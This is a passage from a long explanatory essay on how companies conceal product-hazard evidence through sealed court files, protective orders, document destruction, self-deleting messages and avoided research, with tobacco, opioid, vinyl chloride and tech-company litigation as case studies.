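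One of their proposals would make delay more expensive. Courts can already add interest to damages for the years before judgment, but they often award none, or only simple interest. Compound interest at the company's own borrowing rate would remove much of the gain from paying late, though it wouldn't change the chance that the company never has to pay.

### Vinyl chloride: workers' deaths before discovery

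Sometimes the harm itself exposes a hazard, and lawsuits fill in the history later. Manufacturers use vinyl chloride to make PVC plastic. *Vinyl Chloride* (Sass, Castleman and Wallinga, 2005) quotes a private 1959 letter from a Dow Chemical toxicologist to a counterpart at another manufacturer, B.F. Goodrich. The toxicologist wrote that breathing 500 parts per million through the working week would cause "rather appreciable injury", and added that this opinion was "not ready for dissemination yet". Workplaces allowed 500 parts per million at the time, and an industry experiment had found microscopic damage in rabbits' livers at 200 parts per million.

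In late 1972 the industry learned that the researcher Cesare Maltoni had found cancers in animals at 250 parts per million. Its representatives met government officials the following summer but did not mention the finding. The public learned of the danger in early 1974, when newspapers reported the deaths of three workers at a Goodrich plant in Louisville, Kentucky. All three had angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer. By April 1975 the government had cut the workplace limit to 1 part per million, and nearly every American plant met it within two years.

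The public warning therefore came 15 years after the letter. But the letter was about liver damage in general, and the newspaper reports came only a little over a year after the industry was briefed on Maltoni's cancer findings.

Three deaths were enough to raise the alarm because angiosarcoma is so rare. More common diseases are much harder to trace to a product. An industry-sponsored study in 1991 found 23 deaths from brain and nervous system cancers among vinyl chloride workers, when about 13 were expected. Two years later, two of its four authors said the chemical was probably not the cause. The same problem helps explain why Vioxx stayed on sale for years. Many people who never take the drug have heart attacks, so no single heart attack pointed to it.

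Discovery later showed who had paid for some of the reassurance. In 1988 the epidemiologist Richard Doll published a review that played down the risk of every cancer except liver cancer, without saying who had funded it. Twelve years later, in a suit brought by a worker dying of brain cancer, Doll testified in a deposition that he had done the review for the Chemical Manufacturers Association. The association had paid £12,000 to the charity he chose, the Oxford college he had founded. Readers in 1988 would have wanted to know about the payment, although it does not make his conclusion wrong.

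### The research that never comes out

All of these lags come from secrets that somebody eventually exposed. Any research that is still in a company's files, or that the company threw away, has no publication date to put in a table.

This also makes recent lags look shorter than they are. By the end of 2026, a document from 2003 could have stayed secret for at most 23 years. If a company wrote a damaging report that year and it takes as long to surface as Teague's survey did, the public won't see it until 2048. The table is therefore poor evidence that lawsuits have become faster at exposing documents, even though its three documents from 1997 or later all have shorter lags than the two from 1953 and 1961.

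The 1991 amnesty is a rare indication of how much companies were holding back. The EPA got the 11,000 reports by offering lower penalties, so no plaintiff had to find out what to ask for. Not all of the reports described serious dangers, and some companies may have sent in doubtful material to be safe.

The table is also somewhat biased toward long lags. Tobacco and PFAS are famous partly because the companies kept their secrets for so long, and a hazard that a lawsuit exposes within a year may attract little attention. But research that is never exposed can raise the average more than many quick cases lower it. The five lags in the table average 25 years. If lawsuits exposed half of all concealed research after 25 years and never reached the rest, then 50 years after the companies recorded it, the research would have stayed hidden for an average of 37.5 years, and that average would still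 be rising.

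## Why do documents obtained in lawsuits often stay secret?

Some hazard research stays hidden even after a plaintiff's lawyers have read it. In 2015 Kentucky settled a suit against Purdue and agreed to destroy its copies of about 17 million pages of the company's files.

Secrecy usually builds in stages. A protective order covers what the two sides exchange, and the company marks its own documents confidential. The judge then seals the marked documents that are filed with the court, and the settlement requires the plaintiff to return or destroy the rest.

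### How the layers work

For decades, court rules required the parties to file discovery material with the court, where anyone could read it. After rule changes in the 1980s and 1990s, which companies had pushed for, lawyers exchanged the material privately instead, according to Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019).

A company that wants to stop the other side's lawyers from sharing its documents asks for a protective order. Under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may grant one "for good cause" to protect someone from "annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense". The company has to show good cause with specific facts. *Confidential Discovery*, a Federal Judicial Center guide for judges, cites appeals court rulings that require this for each document. But the two sides usually agree on a blanket order covering everything,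 and the judge signs it without asking for proof.

In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court approved orders that bar a party from publishing information it obtains through pretrial discovery. The leader of a religious group had sued the newspaper for defamation, and a court ordered the group to give the paper information about its donors and members but barred the paper from publishing it. The Supreme Court found no violation of the First Amendment because the paper had obtained the information only through the court's own process. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Appellate court upholds gag on discovery documents* (1995), such an order must rest on good cause, cover only pretrial discovery, and not stop anyone from publishing the same information if they learned it elsewhere.

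A blanket order usually lets each side decide which of its own documents are confidential. Purdue papers published by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts carry the words "access restricted by court order", but the Kentucky order in question had left it to Purdue to choose which papers to stamp. The other side can challenge a stamp, though this takes time and often fails. Philip Thomas, a Mississippi lawyer, received more than 250 boxes of records from Purdue and asked to show the FDA just 21 documents. Purdue called them trade secrets, and in 2010 a federal judge agreed. (Purdue told Reuters that it had given the agency "all or most" of them.)

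The legal test for keeping a document secret becomes much stricter once someone files it with the court. Courts presume that their records are open, because the public needs to see what a judge relied on. Whoever wants a document sealed must give a compelling reason and seal no more than necessary, and the judge must explain the decision even if both sides want secrecy. A memo that was properly confidential may therefore have to be made public once a lawyer attaches it to a motion. But many protective orders require the parties to file documents under seal if the company has marked them confidential, so the company still decides who can read them unless the judge intervenes.

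Return-or-destroy terms take effect when the case ends. After that, a motion to unseal can reach only what is in the court's own file.

### How often do judges seal safety evidence?

The best figures on sealing come from a Reuters investigation that Levine and Girion described to a House subcommittee in *The Federal Judiciary in the 21st Century* (2019). The reporters used machine learning to search 90 million court actions in 3.2 million federal civil suits filed between 2006 and 2016. They found sealed material in at least 65% of product liability cases. That figure is a poor measure of how often hazards are hidden, because it counts plaintiffs' medical records as well as companies' safety studies.

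The reporters then spent several months going through the dockets of 115 of the largest product cases in multidistrict litigation over the previous twenty years, which covered nearly 250,000 individual suits. In 55 of the 115 cases, they found sealed information relevant to public health and safety, according to a story in the series carried by Claims Journal (2019). In 85% of those 55 cases, the judge had given no reason for sealing it.

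The finding that explanations were missing is the most certain, because anyone can check a docket for them. The count of 55 is less certain because the reporters could not read the sealed evidence and relied on descriptions of it in unredacted passages and public papers. Lawyers may have exaggerated what a document showed, and the reporters would have missed any evidence that nobody described. The largest federal cases may also differ from ordinary ones.

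In West Virginia's suit against Purdue, Judge Booker Stephens ruled in 2004 that the evidence could persuade a jury that the company's sales pitch for OxyContin was deceptive, but he kept that evidence sealed. He told Reuters he did so because both Purdue and the state wanted it sealed. The papers showed that OxyContin often wore off before the promised twelve hours, and that sales representatives answered doctors' complaints by recommending bigger doses. The public learned this in 2016, when the Los Angeles Times reported on leaked copies.

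Reuters counts 245,000 overdose deaths from all opioids, including heroin, in those twelve years. Nobody can say how many of those people would have lived if Stephens had unsealed the file. But a doctor whose patient was in pain again after eight hours could have used the information immediately.

The trigger on Remington's Model 700 hunting rifle was prone to misfiring, and the company had known about the defect since the late 1940s. Judges sealed the evidence from the early 1980s until 2014, when a Missouri judge refused to seal it. By then people had blamed the trigger for nearly 200 deaths, some of which may have happened before the first sealing order. Remington then recalled the rifles.

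For a decade, judges also sealed records showing that General Motors knew stronger roofs would save lives in rollover accidents. A Los Angeles judge released them in 2004, and the government tightened its roof standard in 2009. The plaintiffs' lawyers had known what was in the files all along. In Reuters' *How Plaintiff Lawyers Help Corporate America Keep Its Secrets* (2019), Paula Lawlor, who campaigned for years to publish the evidence, asks why they had not warned the public.

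### Kentucky's file on Purdue

Kentucky turned down a share of the money that Purdue set aside for states in 2007 and sued the company instead. The case spent several years in federal court before returning to Pike County in late 2013, and the two sides then agreed on a protective order. The Kentucky Court of Appeals described the order's terms in *Purdue Pharma L.P. v. Boston Globe Life Sciences Media, LLC* (2018). Each side could stamp its own documents confidential. Stamped documents were exempt from the state's open records law, and anyone who filed one with the court had to file it under seal.

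Purdue produced more than 17 million pages, but only a small fraction of them reached the court. One document that did was the transcript of Richard Sackler's August 2015 deposition. STAT believed the deposition was the only time a member of the Sackler family had answered questions under oath about how Purdue marketed OxyContin.

The parties settled that December for $24 million, payable over eight years. Purdue admitted no wrongdoing. A former attorney general had said that the case could bring in $1 billion, WEKU (2017) reported. The settlement kept the protective order in force, and the state agreed to destroy its copies of Purdue's documents, according to Armstrong and Joseph (2018), in *Purdue's secret OxyContin papers should be released, appeals court rules*. (Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *Kentucky Opioid Litigation Documents* says the state could also have returned them.)

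The news site STAT asked the attorney general for the Sackler transcript, but he refused because of the protective order. In March 2016, STAT asked the Pike County court to unseal the case file. Judge Steven Combs granted the request in May but put his order on hold while Purdue appealed.

Purdue argued that the public had no right to these papers because no judge had relied on them to decide the case. Some federal courts apply that rule. The appeals court ruled in December 2018 that Kentucky does not, and that the right of access covers everything in the clerk's files. It added that a claim brought by the state belongs to its people, and that they could not tell whether $24 million was a good settlement without seeing the evidence.

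ProPublica obtained a leaked copy of the transcript and published it with STAT while Purdue was asking the state's supreme court to intervene (ProPublica, *What You Should Know About Richard Sackler's Long-Sought Deposition*). The court declined on August 21, 2019 (Mealey's, 2019), and the rest of the file then became public.

The archive's Kentucky collection has 281 documents, including some that a university professor got through a separate records request, although the Associated Press had reported that 17 million pages were on their way back to Pike County. STAT succeeded partly because Kentucky still requires parties to file depositions with the court, whereas federal rules forbid it until someone uses them in the case. In federal court, the Sackler transcript might never have entered the file, and the state would then have destroyed its copy along with everything else.

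Purdue still had its originals after the state's copies were destroyed. The company's 2025 bankruptcy plan requires it to hand over everything it produced in earlier lawsuits, so the public should eventually get the rest of the Kentucky papers, more than a decade after the state's lawyers had them.

### The pill-shipment ruling

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) keeps a database of opioid shipments, which drug makers and distributors must report. In the national opioid litigation, Judge Dan Polster ordered the agency to give the plaintiffs the figures for 2006 to 2014, under a protective order. The Washington Post and HD Media, a West Virginia newspaper publisher, then requested the data from three of the plaintiffs, counties subject to state public records laws. Polster blocked the requests, calling the data confidential business information that was also crucial to law enforcement.

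In June 2019, the Sixth Circuit overturned Polster's decision by two votes to one (*In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, 2019). The majority noted that Polster had earlier rejected the claim that figures more than three years old could hurt the companies' competitive position. HD Media had already published some of the same data, obtained from West Virginia's attorney general, and neither the DEA nor the companies could point to any resulting harm. HD Media's reporting won a Pulitzer Prize and prompted a congressional investigation. The investigators highlighted two pharmacies, four blocks apart in a town of about 3,000 people, that had received more than 20 million opioid doses.

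The court ruled that Polster could not impose a blanket ban on releasing the data or require that it be returned or destroyed when the litigation ended. All three judges also agreed that he had let the parties seal court filings without adequate reasons, and they told him to review every sealed filing.

Judge Ralph Guy dissented on the data, arguing that the plaintiffs had received it because they needed it for their lawsuit, and that the newspapers could have made a freedom of information request to the DEA. The companies had to report the data to the government, so his objection is weaker than it would be for their private papers. Polster soon lifted his order as it applied to figures through the end of 2012, according to a later Sixth Circuit order.

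### The Zyprexa leak

Leaking documents is much faster than going to court, but it can be expensive for the people who do it. Patients sued Eli Lilly over its antipsychotic Zyprexa, alleging that the company had played down the risks of weight gain and diabetes. David Egilman, a doctor and expert witness for the plaintiffs, received half a million confidential documents and decided that the public should see them. *Second Circuit Upholds Judge Weinstein's Injunction Blocking End Run Around Protective Order* (2010), by the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-side legal group, reports that Egilman called Alex Berenson, a New York Times reporter, who suggested that he contact James Gottstein, a lawyer in Alaska.

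Gottstein subpoenaed the papers from Egilman in another case, and in December 2006 Egilman began sending them. Lilly found out two days later, but Gottstein had already started forwarding the papers to Berenson and others. On December 17, the Times began publishing articles based on them. Lilly then asked for an injunction, and the plaintiffs' lead lawyers joined the request, according to FindLaw's *An Expert's Escapade, a Cautionary Tale*.

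PharmaTimes' *Lilly wins court case to get leaked Zyprexa documents back* reported that in February 2007 Judge Jack Weinstein ordered ten people, including Egilman and Gottstein, to return the documents. An appeals court upheld his order in 2010. Lilly had threatened to seek criminal sanctions against Egilman, who paid the company $100,000 to end the matter. Lilly later pleaded guilty to marketing Zyprexa illegally and agreed to pay $1.4 billion. The plea suggests that Egilman had good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that his leak led to the charges.

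Egilman later read Purdue's files as an expert witness in another suit. This time he went to court, asking Massachusetts to release the evidence from its investigation of the company. At a hearing in 2012, the judge asked sarcastically whether she was supposed to think he was "some noble citizen", and he withdrew the request to avoid setting a bad precedent. He told Reuters, "I could have stopped this."

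### The case for secrecy

Discovery gives opponents access to a company's formulas and plans, and to the medical records of people who never agreed to take part in a lawsuit. A company has less reason to fight each request if it knows the opposing lawyers can't share the documents. Frances Hughes, then a senior official in the West Virginia attorney general's office, said the state accepted Purdue's terms to get the evidence without a long court battle.

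Reviewing every document would also be impossible. At a minute a page, one person working full time would have needed about 142 years to review Purdue's 17 million pages in the Kentucky case. According to a memo published by U.S. Courts, the committee that drafts the federal rules has defended the "practical and significant role" of agreed orders.

This is a strong argument for keeping unfiled documents private until somebody has a reason to look at them, but a much weaker one for sealing the few documents that reach a judge, who has to consider many of them anyway to decide the motion.

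Opponents of reform often quote Arthur Miller, a law professor who argued in the Harvard Law Review in 1991 that nobody had shown court secrecy to harm public health or safety. He wrote that data on the subject was "completely nonexistent". His criticism was fair, although secrecy itself made the data hard to collect. In 2019 Miller told Reuters that its analysis helped to fill the gap, and that he would want an explanation whenever a judge sealed something related to public health. Wanting an explanation is compatible with supporting protective orders.

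#### Florida and Texas

Florida and Texas both adopted anti-secrecy rules in 1990. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids judges to issue orders that conceal a public hazard, and makes private agreements to conceal one unenforceable. Under Texas's Rule 76a, court records are presumed to be open, including some unfiled discovery about probable dangers to public health or safety. Anyone who wants to seal these records must give public notice and argue for sealing at an open hearing.

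Companies still defend and settle product suits in both states, so these rules don't make settlement impossible, but they may make cases slower or settlements more expensive. Testing this would require comparing similar cases from before and after 1990, which the Reuters study did not do. The rules also have limited reach, because many of the biggest product cases end up in federal courts, which largely follow their own rules on secrecy.

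Purdue argued in Kentucky that it would not have settled unless the documents were sealed. The appeals court was not persuaded, and Purdue had other reasons to settle. It had failed to answer a set of the state's factual claims, and the trial judge had ruled that this amounted to admitting them. Settling also avoided a judgment that other plaintiffs could have used against the company.

#### Federal bills

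Since the early 1990s, members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a federal Sunshine in Litigation Act. The usual version would require a judge, before approving secrecy, to check that it would not hide information relevant to public health or safety. Reuters blames corporate lobbying for blocking these bills. None had passed by a September 2019 House hearing, and none appears to have passed since.

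Gjovik (2026), in *Petition for Rulemaking re*, asked the federal judiciary to change how courts apply the existing rule on protective orders. Gjovik complained that some courts now offer ready-made orders, so a company can get one without showing good cause.

### Who can open a file?

Judges have the most power to make lawsuit documents public but little incentive to do so, because they have heavy caseloads and face no penalty for sealing records without explanation. A judge can refuse to sign a blanket secrecy order until the company shows good cause, and can strike out a clause requiring lawyers to return or destroy the documents. A judge can also let lawyers send safety evidence to regulators, an exception on which the federal traffic safety agency issued guidance in 2016. The next year the agency opened an inquiry into Goodyear motor-home tyres, partly because an Arizona judge had released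 the company's records.

Plaintiffs can ask for the same exception before they agree to a protective order. Later they can challenge the confidentiality stamps on individual documents, as Brent Wisner did with Monsanto's, or attach important documents to a motion so that the stricter test applies. But lawyers have to put their client's interests first, and a fight over secrecy can delay the client's compensation. A client who wants the documents published therefore has reason to say so before the lawyers negotiate the order.

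State attorneys general are better placed to insist on openness because they sue on the public's behalf. They can refuse to destroy their copies of a company's documents or to exempt them from open records laws, and they can demand a public archive, as Minnesota did with the tobacco companies. They can also quote the evidence in a complaint. When Massachusetts did this, Purdue asked Dan Polster, a federal judge, to stop the state judge, Janet Sanders, from releasing the complaint in full. He sympathised with the company but decided he had no power to overrule her.

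A newspaper can request documents from any plaintiff that is a public body, or ask to join the case and challenge the secrecy directly. If the parties agreed to a protective order and nobody proved good cause, the Sixth Circuit's ruling puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the documents secret. STAT also got West Virginia's Purdue file opened in 2016, after it had been in a courthouse vault for twelve years. *W.Va. Health Officials Thwarted in Effort to Slow OxyContin Epidemic* (Caffrey, 2016) reports that the file showed Purdue paying a company that managed drug benefits to stop the state's employee health plan from limiting access to OxyContin.

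## Can a company defeat discovery by destroying records or never creating them?

A later judge may open a sealed document, but nobody can open a study that a company has shredded or never ran. American law lets companies delete most of their records as long as they have no reason to expect a lawsuit. Once they do, they must preserve relevant evidence. Destroying or failing to keep it is called spoliation, and a company can lose the case for it.

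### When the duty begins

The duty to preserve records comes from court decisions, and it begins when a lawsuit is pending or reasonably foreseeable. A letter from an injured customer's lawyer clearly meets that test, but a single vague complaint may not. The drafters' notes to the federal rules, reproduced on the e-Discovery Team website, warn judges against hindsight because a company often learns little from an early warning about the later suit.

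The company should then issue a legal hold, an instruction to staff to stop deleting records that may be relevant. It also has to switch off any automatic deletion that would destroy them. Plaintiffs have the same duty, and they usually anticipate the lawsuit before the company does.

Sometimes a regulation or the company's own policy requires it to keep a record for longer. Breaking that requirement does not by itself prove that the company had a duty to this plaintiff to keep the record. But it can still help the plaintiff, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal Judicature, because the lapse looks deliberate if the company knew the requirement and normally followed it.

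### What a judge can do about lost files

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, rewritten in 2015, covers electronic records that a party should have preserved. It applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records and nobody can restore or replace them. If a supplier still has copies of a company's deleted emails, the judge cannot punish the deletion under this rule, even if the company meant to destroy the emails.

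If the records really are gone and the loss prejudiced the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the damage, such as excluding a company report that the missing emails could have contradicted. The judge can also let both sides tell the jury about the deletion, and the jurors may weigh it with the other evidence. But the judge cannot tell them to assume that the emails were bad for the company.

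That instruction requires a finding that the company intended to keep the information from the other side, which Allman (2024) calls "specific intent". The judge may then tell the jurors that they may, or must, presume the lost records were unfavourable, or may end the case in the other side's favour. The plaintiff does not have to prove prejudice separately. If the judge leaves intent to the jurors, they must find it before they infer anything from the loss.

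Before 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed this inference when a company had merely been negligent. The drafters objected that a careless company may well lose files that would have helped it. They were right about the logic, but the change makes carelessness cheaper, and intent is hard to prove when the best evidence of it may be among the deleted messages. (The new rule does not cover paper, so the older decisions can still apply to it.)

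Judges could be cautious even under the old law. In October 1999 the court hearing the government's racketeering case ordered the tobacco companies to preserve documents. For at least two years afterwards, Philip Morris kept deleting emails more than sixty days old. Judge Kessler found this "astounding", according to K&L Gates' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2004). She fined the company $2.75 million and barred from testifying at least eleven witnesses who had broken its own retention rules. But she refused the government's request to infer that Philip Morris marketed cigarettes to young people and manipulated nicotine, which would have decided much of the case on the basis of emails that nobody could read.

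### A harm that appears ten months later

Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice about a medicine on January 1, and the injury appears on November 1. The company may learn of the injury that day, or only when a lawyer writes on February 1 of the next year. The table shows what happens to the record of the conversation.

| The company keeps conversations for | It deletes this one on | If it hears on November 1 | If it hears on February 1 |
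|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | January 31 | Gone for nine months | Gone for a year |
| One year | January 1 of the next year | Still there, with 61 days to stop the deletion | Gone for a month |
| Indefinitely | Never | Still there | Still there |

Under the 30-day policy, the company has probably broken no duty, because it deleted the conversation before it could foresee a suit. The Federal Judicial Center stresses that Rule 37(e) itself creates no duty to preserve evidence. On November 1 the company's logs go back only to October 2, so they might show that the chatbot was still giving the same advice, but not what it told this user. The user may have a copy, and the company may still have internal emails about the problem.

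Under the one-year policy, the outcome depends on how quickly someone warns the company, so the user's lawyer should write to it immediately. Keeping everything preserves the evidence the plaintiff needs but exposes every user's conversations to hackers and future lawsuits.

An earlier complaint can change the result. If another user had threatened on January 15 to sue over the same advice, the company should have expected similar claims and might have had to keep the January 1 conversation. The duty to preserve records therefore protects later victims of a product better than the first one.

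### What the tobacco companies tried to destroy

Smokers had been suing American cigarette makers since 1954, so the companies had reason to expect more lawsuits. A handwritten note about shipping papers to Philip Morris's laboratory in Cologne was found in the files of Thomas Osdene, the company's former director of research. According to the note, staff could use phone and telex because "these will be destroyed". They were to send important letters to his home, where "I will act on them and destroy." Ciresi and colleagues report that when lawyers asked Osdene about the note in 1997, he invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself.

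The note describes a plan and doesn't show which papers, if any, Osdene destroyed, but it fits the way Philip Morris ran the laboratory. Diethelm, Rielle and McKee found in *The whole truth and nothing but the truth* (2004) that the company had set up a complex mechanism to hide its research there. A presentation published by the National Academies quotes an insider who remembered hearing that staff sometimes passed on Osdene's results by word of mouth. If this hearsay is true, no document request could have reached those results, and lawyers could only have learned of them by questioning the right people under oath.

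Claude Teague of R.J. Reynolds believed that the general counsel had advised the company to collect and destroy his 1953 survey of cancer research, but copies survived. Another Reynolds memo included a promise to remove reports from the research files if that became necessary to defend "our present and future suits". It listed two explanations the company could give: misinterpreted data and overcrowded files. As an alternative to removing the reports, their authors could rewrite the objectionable parts.

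According to the record of a 1986 meeting, the chairman of British American Tobacco (BAT) did not want the company to be seen adopting a document destruction policy only once litigation had become a real possibility. Those at the meeting therefore decided against a formal policy and chose a "spring clean" of loose papers at the research centre instead.

A large company will find it difficult to destroy every copy of a record. In 1992 BAT's Canadian affiliate, Imperial Tobacco, destroyed its copies of 60 research reports, and its lawyer sent BAT a list of their reference numbers. BAT still had copies in England, and its files became public after the Minnesota case. Researchers used the lawyer's list to find all 60 reports, which included 47 original studies, 35 of them on the biological effects of tobacco smoke and whether it caused cancer. BAT had developed the policy of destroying records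 in response to a 1989 discovery ruling in which a Canadian judge gave the government access to company research.

#### The McCabe case

Rolah McCabe started smoking at 12 and was dying of lung cancer at 51 when she sued BAT's Australian company in 2001. Her lawyers received 844 documents, 788 of which were advertisements. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an earlier plaintiff had received 11,600 documents from the same defendant. McCabe's lawyers said the company had destroyed thousands of papers after settling that earlier case.

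In March 2002 Justice Geoffrey Eames found that the company had destroyed documents under its "Document Retention Policy" to deny people like McCabe a fair trial, and that it had succeeded. He struck out its defence, which left the jury to decide only how much the company should pay. The jury awarded McCabe $700,000, according to the McCabe Centre's *The McCabe case*.

An appeals court reversed the decision that December. Tobacco Control Laws' *British American Tobacco Australia Services Ltd v. Cowell* (2002) summarises the court's reasons. The judges accepted that the company had not complied with its discovery obligations, but thought Eames could have ordered further disclosure or a fuller explanation. They also held that he had wrongly relied on privileged documents when he criticised the company's lawyers. They said a court should intervene over papers destroyed before a suit began only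 if the destruction was an attempt to pervert the course of justice or contempt of court, neither of which McCabe had alleged.

This test is much harder to meet than the American one. A plaintiff in the United States would have had to show that the company could foresee more suits from smokers, and the company had just settled one.

McCabe died before the appeal decision. Australia's High Court refused to hear her daughter's appeal, and the parties settled confidentially in 2011. In a later case, another Australian judge was persuaded on the evidence he had seen that the company had drafted or adopted the policy for the purpose of a fraud. IDM's *US Tobacco Ruling* quotes him asking why three English lawyers had to visit a scientific library if the policy allowed the company to destroy only papers of no business value. His finding was provisional, and the High Court later barred him from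 hearing a different case against the company because he might appear to have prejudged it. The state of Victoria responded to McCabe's case by making it a crime to destroy documents to keep them out of a likely lawsuit.

### Messages that delete themselves

A company doesn't need to purge its records deliberately if its software deletes messages automatically. Many of Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee chose to save them. When app developers and others sued over its app store, Google let employees under a legal hold decide which chats to keep. Judge James Donato ruled in March 2023 that this fell short of Google's duty to preserve evidence, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs on the issue.

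That December, in the case brought by Epic Games, Donato told the jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google, and they found for Epic. 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI* quotes Donato as saying he had "never seen anything so egregious", but wrongly says Google was only scolded.

Two other judges imposed no penalty for the same practice. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, and said that sanctions over the chats would not change that result. He warned that companies let employees decide what to preserve at their own peril. Judge Leonie Brinkema took a similar approach in a 2025 online advertising case. Google had left plenty of other evidence in both cases. If a company deleted more thoroughly, the plaintiff might be unable to prove anything unless the court inferred that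 the missing records were unfavorable to the company.

In February 2026 OpenAI accused Elon Musk's company xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence in xAI's lawsuit alleging that OpenAI and Apple were stifling competition (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight*, 2026). OpenAI said xAI had told employees to use messaging tools that automatically delete messages, even while it was planning the suit, and had produced no emails or text messages.

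The accusation came from an opponent with an interest in making it, and the court had not ruled on it when 9to5Mac covered it. Missing emails do not prove destruction, since xAI might still have had them and not handed them over. But if xAI did use such tools for its discussions while preparing to sue, it would struggle to argue that it could not foresee the lawsuit.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

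In a different lawsuit, The New York Times and other news organisations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and accused it of losing evidence. They said that deleted ChatGPT conversations might have shown users getting their articles without paying. OpenAI normally removed a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The order could not restore conversations that had already been deleted. It covered most consumer accounts, but OpenAI said it did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu customers.

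OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users and covered vast numbers of conversations unrelated to the news. Some users tried to join the case to protect their privacy, and one warned of a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang turned them down, reasonably distinguishing storing a conversation from letting the government or a newspaper read it. But the users were not parties to the suit, and some had deleted their chats because they did not want a company to keep them.

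District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October, Wang approved an agreement between the two sides that ended, as of September 26, OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted conversations. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts that the news organisations had identified. An order limited from the start to those accounts or to a random sample might have given the plaintiffs much of what they needed while burdening everyone else far less.

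### Never doing the research

A company can avoid creating damaging test results by not testing its product. The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that liability law rewards this. An injured person has to prove that the product can cause their illness, which may take years of expensive research. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but evidence of harm would help people sue it.

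A company can lower its expected costs by not testing a product, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a safety study costs $5 million and has a 20% chance of finding a serious hazard, which would cost the company $200 million in lost sales and compensation. The expected cost of testing is $5 million plus 20% of $200 million, or $45 million. If the company does not test and the product is dangerous, outside scientists have a 25% chance of proving it, and the company then pays $400 million. The expected cost of not testing is 20% × 25% × $400 million, or $20 million.

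Wagner proposed shifting the burden of proof. If a manufacturer had failed to do basic safety tests, a court would presume that its product caused an injury when the link was plausible, unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. In the example, a company that had to pay whenever its untested product was dangerous would expect to lose $80 million, so testing would be cheaper. The company might also have to pay for some injuries that its product did not cause.

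One reply is that manufacturers already have a duty to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court said that an asbestos maker must test its product and know it as well as an expert would. Judge Fitzpatrick applied a similar duty to the tobacco companies in Minnesota. Philip Morris's head of research, Helmut Wakeham, warned in 1964 that failing to do medical research "could give rise to negligence charges".

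The duty weakens Wagner's argument but does not defeat it. Plaintiffs who prove that a company should have run a study must usually still show what the study would have found and that the product caused their illness. Many courts also refuse to treat failure to test as a separate ground for suing. A company that never learned of a hazard can also more easily resist claims for fraud or punitive damages.

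#### Do companies really avoid research?

The tobacco files contain the clearest evidence that some companies avoid creating damaging records. In the mid-1960s someone at Reynolds told Jim Fredrickson, who was studying cancer-causing chemicals in smoke, to record his work in laboratory notebooks and not write a final report. Notebooks are discoverable too, but much easier to overlook. Reynolds closed its animal laboratory in 1970, after early results there had shown marked emphysema in mice that inhaled smoke. Lawyers also screened proposals to the industry's research council. They saw particular danger in a study of how nicotine affected rats before birth, and the council apparently shelved some of the proposals the lawyers reviewed.

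The Philip Morris scientist William Dunn explained the reasoning in a 1980 memo. Under the traditional legal strategy, he wrote, the companies would say that they were "ignorant of any relationship between smoking and disease" and that they did no biological research. By then the lawyers had relaxed this position somewhat, but they still wanted any work on nicotine as a drug kept quiet.

In 1984 Philip Morris shut down Victor DeNoble's nicotine research and dismissed him. An outside law firm called such work "ill-advised from a litigation point of view", and a later internal summary suggested that this advice had prompted the decision. According to the same summary, however, DeNoble lost his job in the spring and the firm sent its analysis in July. If those dates are right, the written analysis can't have been the cause, though the lawyers may have given the same advice earlier. Ciresi and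 colleagues doubt that Philip Morris gave up all nicotine research, because its business depended on nicotine.

Companies mostly made these decisions in anticipation of exposure. There is less evidence that companies cut research after their secrets came out. The best recent example is Meta. Frances Haugen leaked its internal studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers in 2021, and The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that Meta had tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects within weeks. Current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers then screened, edited and sometimes blocked studies of children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. That figure does not show how many proposals the lawyers rejected or how many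 researchers decided not to submit.

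## Why does discovery usually need someone who has already been harmed?

A company has no duty to show its safety research to a stranger, even if it keeps every record. Discovery begins only after someone brings a claim that a court will hear, and for a dangerous product, that is usually someone the product has already hurt.

### Suing over a future harm

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, that can be traced to the defendant, and that a ruling could remedy. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) makes it hard to sue over a danger that has not yet materialised. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their calls abroad. The Court held, five to four, that a threatened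 injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to avoid it. Because the surveillance was secret, they could not prove that anyone had listened to them.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses could claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because they had faced only a risk that somebody would see the alert. The Court accepted that a risk can justify an injunction, an order to stop the conduct, if it is "sufficiently imminent and substantial".

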